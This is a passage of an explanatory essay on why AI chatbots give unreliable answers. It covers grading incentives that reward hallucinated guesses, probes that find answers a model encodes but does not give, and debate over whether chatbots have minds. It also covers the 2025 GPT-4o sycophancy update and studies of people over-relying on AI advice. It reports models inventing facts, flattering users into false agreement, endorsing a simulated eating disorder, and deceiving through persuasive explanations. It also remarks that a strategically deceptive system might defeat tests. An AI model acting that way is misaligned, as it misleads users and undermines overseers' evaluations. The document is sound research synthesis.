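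| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same four researchers later tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the precaution reduced errors but lowered the score, because some of the discarded answers were right. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and adapted the precaution to it, the precaution improved the score at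 every error penalty they tried. Without it, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

This is good evidence that ordinary grading can make a useful precaution look like a drop in performance. It is weaker evidence that grading caused these models to guess, because the researchers didn't train any models under different rules. Stating the rule is also not enough to prevent guessing. Models that were told the penalties still answered too often, and DeepSeek-V3 invented a birthday despite instructions to give one only if it knew it.

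### How often current models invent answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how well they recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The total is scaled to between −100 and 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

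Scores have risen a lot since then. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The model answers 79% correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%. This means that when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

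Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 43 on an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, with 67% of answers right. That implies it got 24% wrong and declined or partly answered 9%, the same share as the newer model. If the questions were similarly difficult, the newer model halved its errors by getting more answers right, not by declining more often.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model could reach 0% by declining every question, so having the lowest rate doesn't mean knowing the most. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third. If Gemini 4 Carbon had answered 70% of the questions correctly, its overall score would have been 70 − 0.04 × 30 = 68.8, ahead of Claude's, so it must have answered fewer than 70%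 correctly.

Which model to prefer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were nine points, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, less than it would get for declining every question. It might have declined more often, though, if told about such a penalty.

### Answers that a model encodes but does not give

A model asked for an obscure birthday probably lacks the date. In other cases, a model gives a wrong answer even though it carries information that favours the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Inside-Out*, using three fairly small models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the right answer if it had not come up. They then scored the candidates in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output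 probabilities, while another came from a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal numbers.

Their measure of knowledge is how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, across all pairs of right and wrong answers. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Its output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

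On average, the probe's measure of knowledge was 40% higher than the best measure based on output. The gap was 14% for Meta's Llama and 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Calling this "knowledge" is generous. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than coming up with it, for people as well as models. In the Volvo case, the probe's top-ranked answer, "Volvo Buses", scored only 0.465 out of 1, so the probe identified the best candidate without high confidence. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same four kinds of question, and the earlier probes that Levinstein and Herrmann examined failed on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. Larger models may behave differently.

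Even so, the finding matters for the third condition for reliance, that a system's answer matches what it has worked out. Turing's machine failed this condition because its programmers had programmed it to make mistakes. Gemma 2 seems to fail it without that instruction, and the user sees only "BMW". The information is also hard to recover. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the model's 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the right answer was often not among them.

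### Do the errors show that there is no mind?

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot tries to perceive the world and misperceives it. They prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, and they apply the word to ChatGPT's output even when it is true. Bullshitting in this sense differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

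The mathematics of pretraining supports part of this charge, since training rewards probable text whether or not it is true. The account of grading fits the charge less well, because a student who guesses in an exam is not indifferent to the truth when only a right answer earns the point. The student is hiding how unsure they are. The Volvo case also fits the charge poorly, because Gemma 2 carried information about which answer was right. But its output did not reflect that information, so a defender of the charge could reply that the indifference lies in the output.

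Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take nearly the opposite view. They hold that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026) and that it has beliefs, desires and knowledge. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a mental capacity is missing. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, get facts wrong and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Adults misremember events and cling to opinions against the evidence, which they can do only if they have opinions.

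Critics can answer that chatbots make stranger mistakes than children do. Cappelen and Dever discuss a question, adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, about the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. ChatGPT 3.5 replied that Dave Yeates had walked across the seabed at low tide in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes. When they next asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered that no one could, because the water was too wide and deep. Hofstadter concluded from similar answers that there were no concepts behind the words.

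The question presupposes that somebody has walked across, so no direct answer could be correct. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a system with a strong compulsion to do what people ask might invent one anyway. This is possible, but a defender who is free to make up a new character trait for each mistake can explain away any mistake. Cappelen and Dever do accept some limits, and deny that ELIZA, an early chatbot, had such capacities, because its abilities were too narrow and inflexible.

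Cappelen and Dever also argue directly that ChatGPT aims at truth. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so. Similarly, they say, training favoured network settings that reproduced text whose authors were mostly trying to say true things. This argument is stronger for capitals than for birthdays. Training rewards a model for matching the text, and where the facts follow no pattern, a model that matches the text well will still produce false dates. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a diseased heart still has the aim of circulating blood, but then we can't tell from a system's aim how often it succeeds.

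In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend the more modest view that the way people ordinarily talk about chatbots gives us some reason to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to them, though further evidence could overturn it. They are more cautious about consciousness, which requires more of a system than belief does.

One argument against attributing intelligence to AI systems is that a system with a real ability should succeed on every task that the ability is enough for, so a failure suggests that something else explained its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of reasoning but reply, like Millière and Buckner, that a system may fail for reasons other than lacking the ability. In a standard memory experiment, people study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, wake" and later report wrongly, and often confidently, that it included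 "sleep", because the related words brought it to mind. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel with some hallucinations, in which a model states something as fact when it only fits the context.

The comparison is a good reason not to infer from a false answer that a system has no mind, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe the answer. Someone who wrongly remembers seeing "sleep" on the list has a mind and is sincere, but we would still want to check the list before relying on that memory.

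### Whether models have degrees of confidence

Guesses would do less harm if models could flag them. Researchers often write as if a model had a definite degree of confidence in each answer, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine whether it does. They describe three ways to measure this confidence. A researcher can ask the model how sure it is, ask it whether a statement is true and look up the probability it assigns to the word "True", or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the third method puts its confidence at about 95%.

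By the third method, DeepSeek-V3 had very little confidence in any date for Kalai's birthday, although each reply looked as definite as a correct one would. Repeating a question can also mislead. Gemma 2 would have named BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 about 76% of the time, which suggests it was confident in a false answer, but the probe ranked "BMW" fifth out of six candidates. It is hard to say which result, if either, reflects the model's real degree of confidence.

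Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute confidence to models mean it literally. They also think models may plausibly have confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. But they warn that even if models do have it, the methods used to measure it may not track it, in which case most of the attributions would be false.

Keeling and Street note that engineers need only calibrated estimates to judge how far to believe a model's statements, whether or not those estimates reflect any inner confidence. The same is true for users.

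If Cappelen and Dever are right, the invented birthdays do not show that DeepSeek-V3 lacks a mind. But by the same argument, having a mind would not make its next date less likely to be a guess, since creatures with minds often guess and make things up. Someone who needs Kalai's birthday for a form needs to know whether the model had learned the date or looked it up, not whether it has a mind. If they can't find out, they should ask Kalai.

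## The flattering GPT-4o update: when a system's aims make its answers less reliable

Models often invent birthdays because they lack the dates. They can also give a wrong answer to a question they could answer correctly, because the user seems to want that answer. Researchers call this tendency to put pleasing or agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy "sycophancy". The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

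The release was complete a day later, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

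OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, published on 2 May, describes the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

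Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured approval, which the new training signal also rewarded.

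### How rewarding approval produces sycophancy

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the sum in Turing's paper, 34957 plus 70764, and it correctly answers 105721. The user replies, "I believe the answer is 105621." A sycophantic chatbot apologises and agrees, although the user has given no evidence that its first answer was wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training affects the choice between apologising and standing firm. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns a score *r* for each answer from their choices, and training then favours answers with high scores. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

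(old probability) × e^(β*r*),

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward.

In a widely used version of the method, if people prefer an apology to standing firm 60% of the time, the apology scores ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of an apology by 1.5^β, where a larger β means stronger training. A model that used to apologise 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) would apologise 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5, so strong training can turn a mild preference among raters into the model's usual behaviour. If people had preferred standing firm 60% of the time, training at β = 5 would have cut apologies to 3%.

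The result also depends on how often the model apologised before training. If it had apologised only 1% of the time, the same preference for apologies would have raised that to 7% at β = 5. The example assumes that all apologies score alike. In practice, under strong training, a few apologies with very high scores can make apologising more common even if standing firm scores better on average.

The evidence that people prefer agreement is more mixed than this story suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets in which people compared pairs of answers. In one from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, with annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where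 the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, but the annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company's choice of raters could therefore determine whether training makes a model more or less agreeable.

Developers also use AI judges to score answers, and these judges can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rules for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on rules for 20 qualities they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against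 36.9% when trained on rules that favoured the opposite qualities. The difference was small, even though the rules were chosen to produce one, but it was still growing when training stopped.

### When reading the user better makes the answers worse

If you attribute beliefs to a chatbot, you will soon be tempted to attribute desires to it too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. If you think the chatbot believes the sum is 105721 and you see it write 105621, you will look for a desire that explains this, and the obvious one is wanting to please you.

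If the chatbot does have this aim, its skill at understanding people makes it less reliable. Imagine a system that works out the right answer 95% of the time and has a user whose own opinion is right 60% of the time. Whenever it detects the user's opinion, it repeats it. If it detects the opinion in a share *d* of cases, regardless of who is right, its answers are correct at a rate of

0.95(1 − *d*) + 0.60*d* = 0.95 − 0.35*d*.

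A system that detects the user's opinion 20% of the time is right 88% of the time. If it detects the opinion 90% of the time, its accuracy falls to 63.5%, hardly better than the user's alone.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented people, each designed to draw agreement that the person's claim did not deserve. They then gave the messages to 14 models, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person. The correct profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a very different person had almost no effect.

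The models therefore did worse when they had accurate information about the person they were answering. Chatbots with memory have such information all the time. OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Since the people and messages were artificial, we can infer little from the 7-point increase about the size of the effect in ordinary use.

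Attributing a mind to a system can therefore be a reason to rely on it less. A pocket calculator can't detect which answer you want, so its agreement is better evidence that you are right than a perceptive flatterer's. But perceptiveness is harmful only when the system also aims to please. A good teacher also works out what a pupil believes, in order to find the pupil's mistake.

Users may not notice which kind of system they are using. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarises experiments with 2,405 people that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science*. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI about a dispute, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise to the other person. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more eager to use it again, so a company that trains on their approval would reward the behaviour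 that misled them.

### Does the model want to please, or did training reward approval?

"It wants to please" describes the chatbot from the intentional stance, and "its training rewarded approval" describes it from the design stance. Both lead us to expect it to give in about Turing's sum. To find out which description predicts its errors better, we need cases where the two lead us to expect different answers.

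One such case is an answer that the user will never see. People who flatter to win approval have little reason to do it when the other person won't find out, but a trained habit might continue. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on factual questions, each accompanied by a user's wrong suggestion. The models were told either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The suggestion shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The researchers had checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information when it mattered.

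The models also followed false claims from other sources. An apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed them far more than the user did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts consists largely of giving too much weight to any claim in the prompt. Still, an unsupported claim moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

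They found further support in two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights that helped the models give in to users, about one in every ten million, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but also became less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources.

These results count against the idea that the model wants approval, but we can still take the intentional stance and describe the model as gullible. This description fits the evidence better, although we arrive at it only after seeing the results.

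*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested the effect of wording by asking 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, in which either option was reasonable. Many recent models agreed less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 points. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Both wordings show what the user hopes to hear, so a system that aimed to please should respond to them in the same way.

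Parikh thinks the newer models are responding to the form of the request. Training against sycophancy on similar phrases could produce this pattern, but Parikh couldn't see how the companies had trained their models and leaves the cause open. Nearly every model also agrees more with "maybe?" than with "right?", and the evidence about the cause of this quirk is firmer. Researchers can compare versions of four open models from different stages of training. None showed this difference after pretraining, but all four did by the end of training, by 10 to 28 points.

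"It wants to please" is a useful warning for someone chatting with a model, but a poor guide to the details. The design description is a better guide to private answers, and OpenAI could have used it to spot the risk before anyone had talked to the updated GPT-4o. But it is too general to predict that "right?" and "I've settled on it" will have opposite effects, which Parikh could learn only by trying them.

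### Deliberate deception or reflex

A chatbot that replaces a right answer with a wrong one might seem to be deceiving its user. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish several levels of deception. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden may whine when it doesn't need to go out. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false.

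Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether the dog is more like the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a learned habit. Hiding a model's answer from the user is a similar test, and the result suggests the models were not bluffing.

But the test doesn't tell us what the chatbot believes after the user objects. It may still believe the sum is 105721 and be saying something it believes is false, or the objection may have changed its belief, so that it is sincere but wrong. The user sees 105621 in both cases. Under the four conditions for reliance, the chatbot has failed to say what it worked out in the first case and has worked out the wrong result in the second.

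A prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its false statements were not lies. They add that a model in a plain conversation takes few actions that could contradict its words, and that nobody knows which desires to attribute to it. Two parts of the triad, belief and desire, are therefore uncertain, and the third, action, can't settle them.

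Developers can reduce sycophancy without answering this question. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure it from a system's behaviour and adjust the training, whereas a system that deceived strategically might try to defeat such tests.

### Whether sycophancy has fallen

The companies' own measurements show large improvements. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its main GPT-5 chat model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of test messages. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users. In 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on its predecessor, though slightly more prone to overly discouraging "wet blanket" replies.

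However, Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, found almost no difference in sycophancy between Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Across 8,830 responses from three generations of Google's Gemini models to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the two averaged 1.43 and 1.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the generation between them did worse. The choice of model also matters a great deal. Without any profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the messages.

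The rate of sycophancy also varies by subject. In a study that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users can seldom look up the right answer on these two subjects.

A low score can also be misleading. Many recent models would do well on a test that always used "right?", but they still give in to a user who sounds unsure. Stubbornness also lowers the score. When Shapira and colleagues tested models with suggested answers that were right half of the time, Claude Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also much harder to correct. Opus 5 accepted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 accepted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 accepted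 27% and Sonnet 5 accepted 98%.

Users have some influence over the answers they get. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it.

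## The population quiz: whether people take more advice from AI they judge intelligent

Wrong answers do most of their harm when people act on them, and people may be more likely to act on them if they think the system is intelligent. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested for this connection by giving 410 adults in the United States a quiz about the populations of countries, reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*.

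The quiz had 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own answer. The advice really came from ten people who had taken the quiz earlier. Each participant saw the answers of one of them, so the advice was about as good as the participants' own answers.

Before or after the quiz, participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental capacities. Ten, including reasoning, planning, knowing and memory, measured how intelligent they thought it was. The other ten, including happiness, fear and guilt, measured how much they thought it could feel, which the researchers call experience. The average ratings were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

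Participants who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took more of its advice. In the main statistical model, participants who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched answers roughly 3 percentage points more often when its advice disagreed with theirs. Those who gave it higher experience ratings switched less often, although this relationship was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased.

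The researchers mainly wanted to know about consciousness, which they asked about separately. Fifty-seven percent of participants thought ChatGPT might be conscious to some degree. Those who rated it as more conscious tended to say they trusted it more in general, but they did not take more of its advice.

### How good the advice was

Participants chose the right country 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice and 63.1% of the time after, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The advice was right 62.5% of the time.

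These figures also show how often the advice was right when it mattered. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Let *a* be the share of questions on which only the participant was right, and *b* the share on which only the advice was right. They disagreed on 38.6% of questions, so

*a* + *b* = 38.6% and *a* − *b* = 62.7% − 62.5% = 0.2%,

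which gives *a* = 19.4% and *b* = 19.2%. In a disagreement, then, the advice was right about half the time. Participants switched in 58% of disagreements, or about nine times in the 40 questions, and they spoiled a right answer almost as often as they corrected a wrong one.

The advice could have helped participants much more. A participant who always knew when to switch would have finished with 62.7% + 19.2% = 81.9% correct. Even participants who couldn't tell when to switch could have learned which answers to doubt. They agreed with the advice on 61.4% of questions, and both were right on 62.7% − 19.4% = 43.3%, so an answer they agreed on was right about 70% of the time. When they disagreed, the participant's final answer would be right about half the time, whichever of the two countries they chose.

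Participants who happened to receive more accurate advice did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent, even when they gave their ratings after the quiz. They also did not take its advice more often. But they had little chance to notice how accurate the advice was, which weakens this evidence. The only feedback the researchers describe was on occasional attention checks, which asked what ChatGPT had just chosen. The result does suggest that people had formed an opinion of ChatGPT's intelligence before the quiz and that answering 40 questions barely changed it.

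Participants who believed the label had a decent reason to switch, because many texts give the populations of large countries and the real ChatGPT would probably have done better than 62.5%. But the label was false, and participants could not have learned this from the screen.

The study also can't show that judging a system intelligent causes people to rely on it. Enthusiasm for technology might raise both the ratings and the willingness to take advice. It seems less likely that taking advice led people to rate the adviser more highly, because the ratings were similar whether people gave them before or after the quiz. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change how intelligent the system seems and see whether reliance changes too.

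The setting also limits how far the result generalises. Participants lost nothing by being wrong, and they took part in July and August 2024, when chatbots were less capable and less familiar. Colombatto and colleagues add that a capacity for emotion might count in an adviser's favour if the question were about a relationship rather than the population of Colombia.

### What makes a chatbot seem intelligent

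Even a very simple program can give people the impression of a mind. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. If you typed that you were sad, it might ask how long you had been sad. It had no information about sadness or about you beyond the words you had typed. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) recount in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that it still fooled people.

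ELIZA mostly asked questions, so it gave its users few answers to rely on. Modern chatbots make factual claims, and their fluent writing may influence how people judge those claims. Communication scientists at Radboud University tested this by varying how fluently a chatbot wrote and whether it made mistakes about *The Lord of the Rings*. Users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

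The ratings may have been equal because the eloquent chatbot's mistakes lowered its rating by about as much as its eloquence raised it. But mistakes are harder to notice than eloquence, since spotting an error about Tolkien's plot takes some knowledge of the book. Readers without that knowledge may have only the chatbot's fluency to judge by.

The same thing can happen with more serious subjects. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant, and each person sent it one question from a prepared list. The assistant always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Its style was either more or less conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people found the information more credible when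 the style was more conversational.

Explanations can also make a false answer more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people to judge news headlines with help from an AI system. The system sometimes only labelled a headline true or false, and sometimes also explained why. Misleading explanations raised belief in false headlines more than wrong labels alone did, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations. A reader who takes a detailed argument as a sign of knowledge would therefore have done worse in this experiment than one who saw only the label.

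A friendly style may even be a sign of lower accuracy. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes how Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. The warmer versions were significantly more likely to make factual errors and to agree with users' false beliefs. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people agreed more with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warm.

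In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) found no significant difference in trust when a chatbot used more human-like wording. Among their 606 participants, those who thought the chatbot more intelligent tended to trust it more, much as people in the population quiz tended to take more advice from AI they judged intelligent. Perhaps wording matters mainly when it makes a system seem more knowledgeable or agreeable, but these experiments used different wordings and measures, so the comparison is rough.

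Fluency also can't explain why participants took the advice in the population quiz, since it was just the name of a country, with no explanation. Participants knew only that the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT, and that was enough for them to switch their answers in most cases where they had disagreed with it.

### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

Participants in the quiz had to pick a country, so it couldn't show whether advice affects people's willingness to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Few texts mention such details, so a language model is likely to make them up. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, the model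 they used, got the questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people who could not consult the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could. The live AI sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved from it, and the figures were 44% and 3% respectively. The researchers counted "I don't know", blanks and random typing as declining, but counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer. They had planned to check this sorting with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but both models were unreliable at it.

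The next three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 3 reminded participants of these payments at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
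|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, their average confidence when no money was at stake was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

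The payments follow the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Declining a question neither earns nor loses money, so answering pays on average only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, people without AI got 27% of the paid questions right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over the whole quiz.

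Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who thinks an AI is more than 50% likely to know the colour of a turtle should give its answer, even with money at stake. That belief wasn't absurd, since GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right when the researchers tried the questions on them, though all three failed on the hardest one.

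The effect of money is better evidence that people relied too much on the AI. The payments gave people no new information about films or the AI, yet in Study 3 they reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and in all three experiments people with AI got more answers right when paid. They must have been able to doubt the advice more than they did when nothing was at stake. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of this. Money made people decline slightly more often in most conditions, with or without AI, and the gap between people with and without AI remained large.

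These experiments did not measure how intelligent people thought the AI was, and participants never saw the model's name. They show that having an answer available can make people much less willing to admit ignorance, but not whether this happens because people admire the system. People might trust the AI, or they might find it easier to copy an answer than to leave a blank. The researchers also chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the drop in accuracy does not estimate what happens in ordinary use. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right makes people equally unwilling to admit ignorance.

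Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. When people saw the advice may explain part of the difference. In the population quiz, participants had to choose a country before they saw the advice, and they kept their choice in 42% of disagreements. In the film experiments, participants could read the AI's answer before forming their own. If so, writing down your own guess first would be an easy precaution.

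### Familiar ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus examines five ways of deciding whether to believe a stranger's claim online and concludes that chatbots undermine all of them to some extent. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. He is concerned with what people ought to believe, while the experiments record what they do believe. Still, the evidence supports some parts of his argument much better than others.

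One method is to rely on authority, believing a claim because it comes from a reputable source. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority, because it has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world. He acknowledges that one model learned to track an Othello board, but points out that it trained only on Othello games. A chatbot has also trained on the history of the game and criticism of Shakespeare's *Othello*, either of which might lead it to make a wrong move.

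This might explain why a chatbot makes strange mistakes, but it doesn't follow that a chatbot can't earn a reputation. AlphaFold 2 earned one for its protein predictions. Magnus's stronger argument is that no single accuracy figure describes a chatbot. The population quiz adds another difficulty, which is that a reputation attaches to a name. Participants followed answers labeled "ChatGPT" that came from strangers no better informed than themselves.

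His argument about style has the best support. If someone writes like a physicist, that is some reason to believe them about physics, because people usually learn the subject while learning to talk about it. A language model can learn the style without learning the facts equally well. The Radboud result suggests that readers still reward the style. The retrained models at Oxford became less accurate as they became more pleasant to read.

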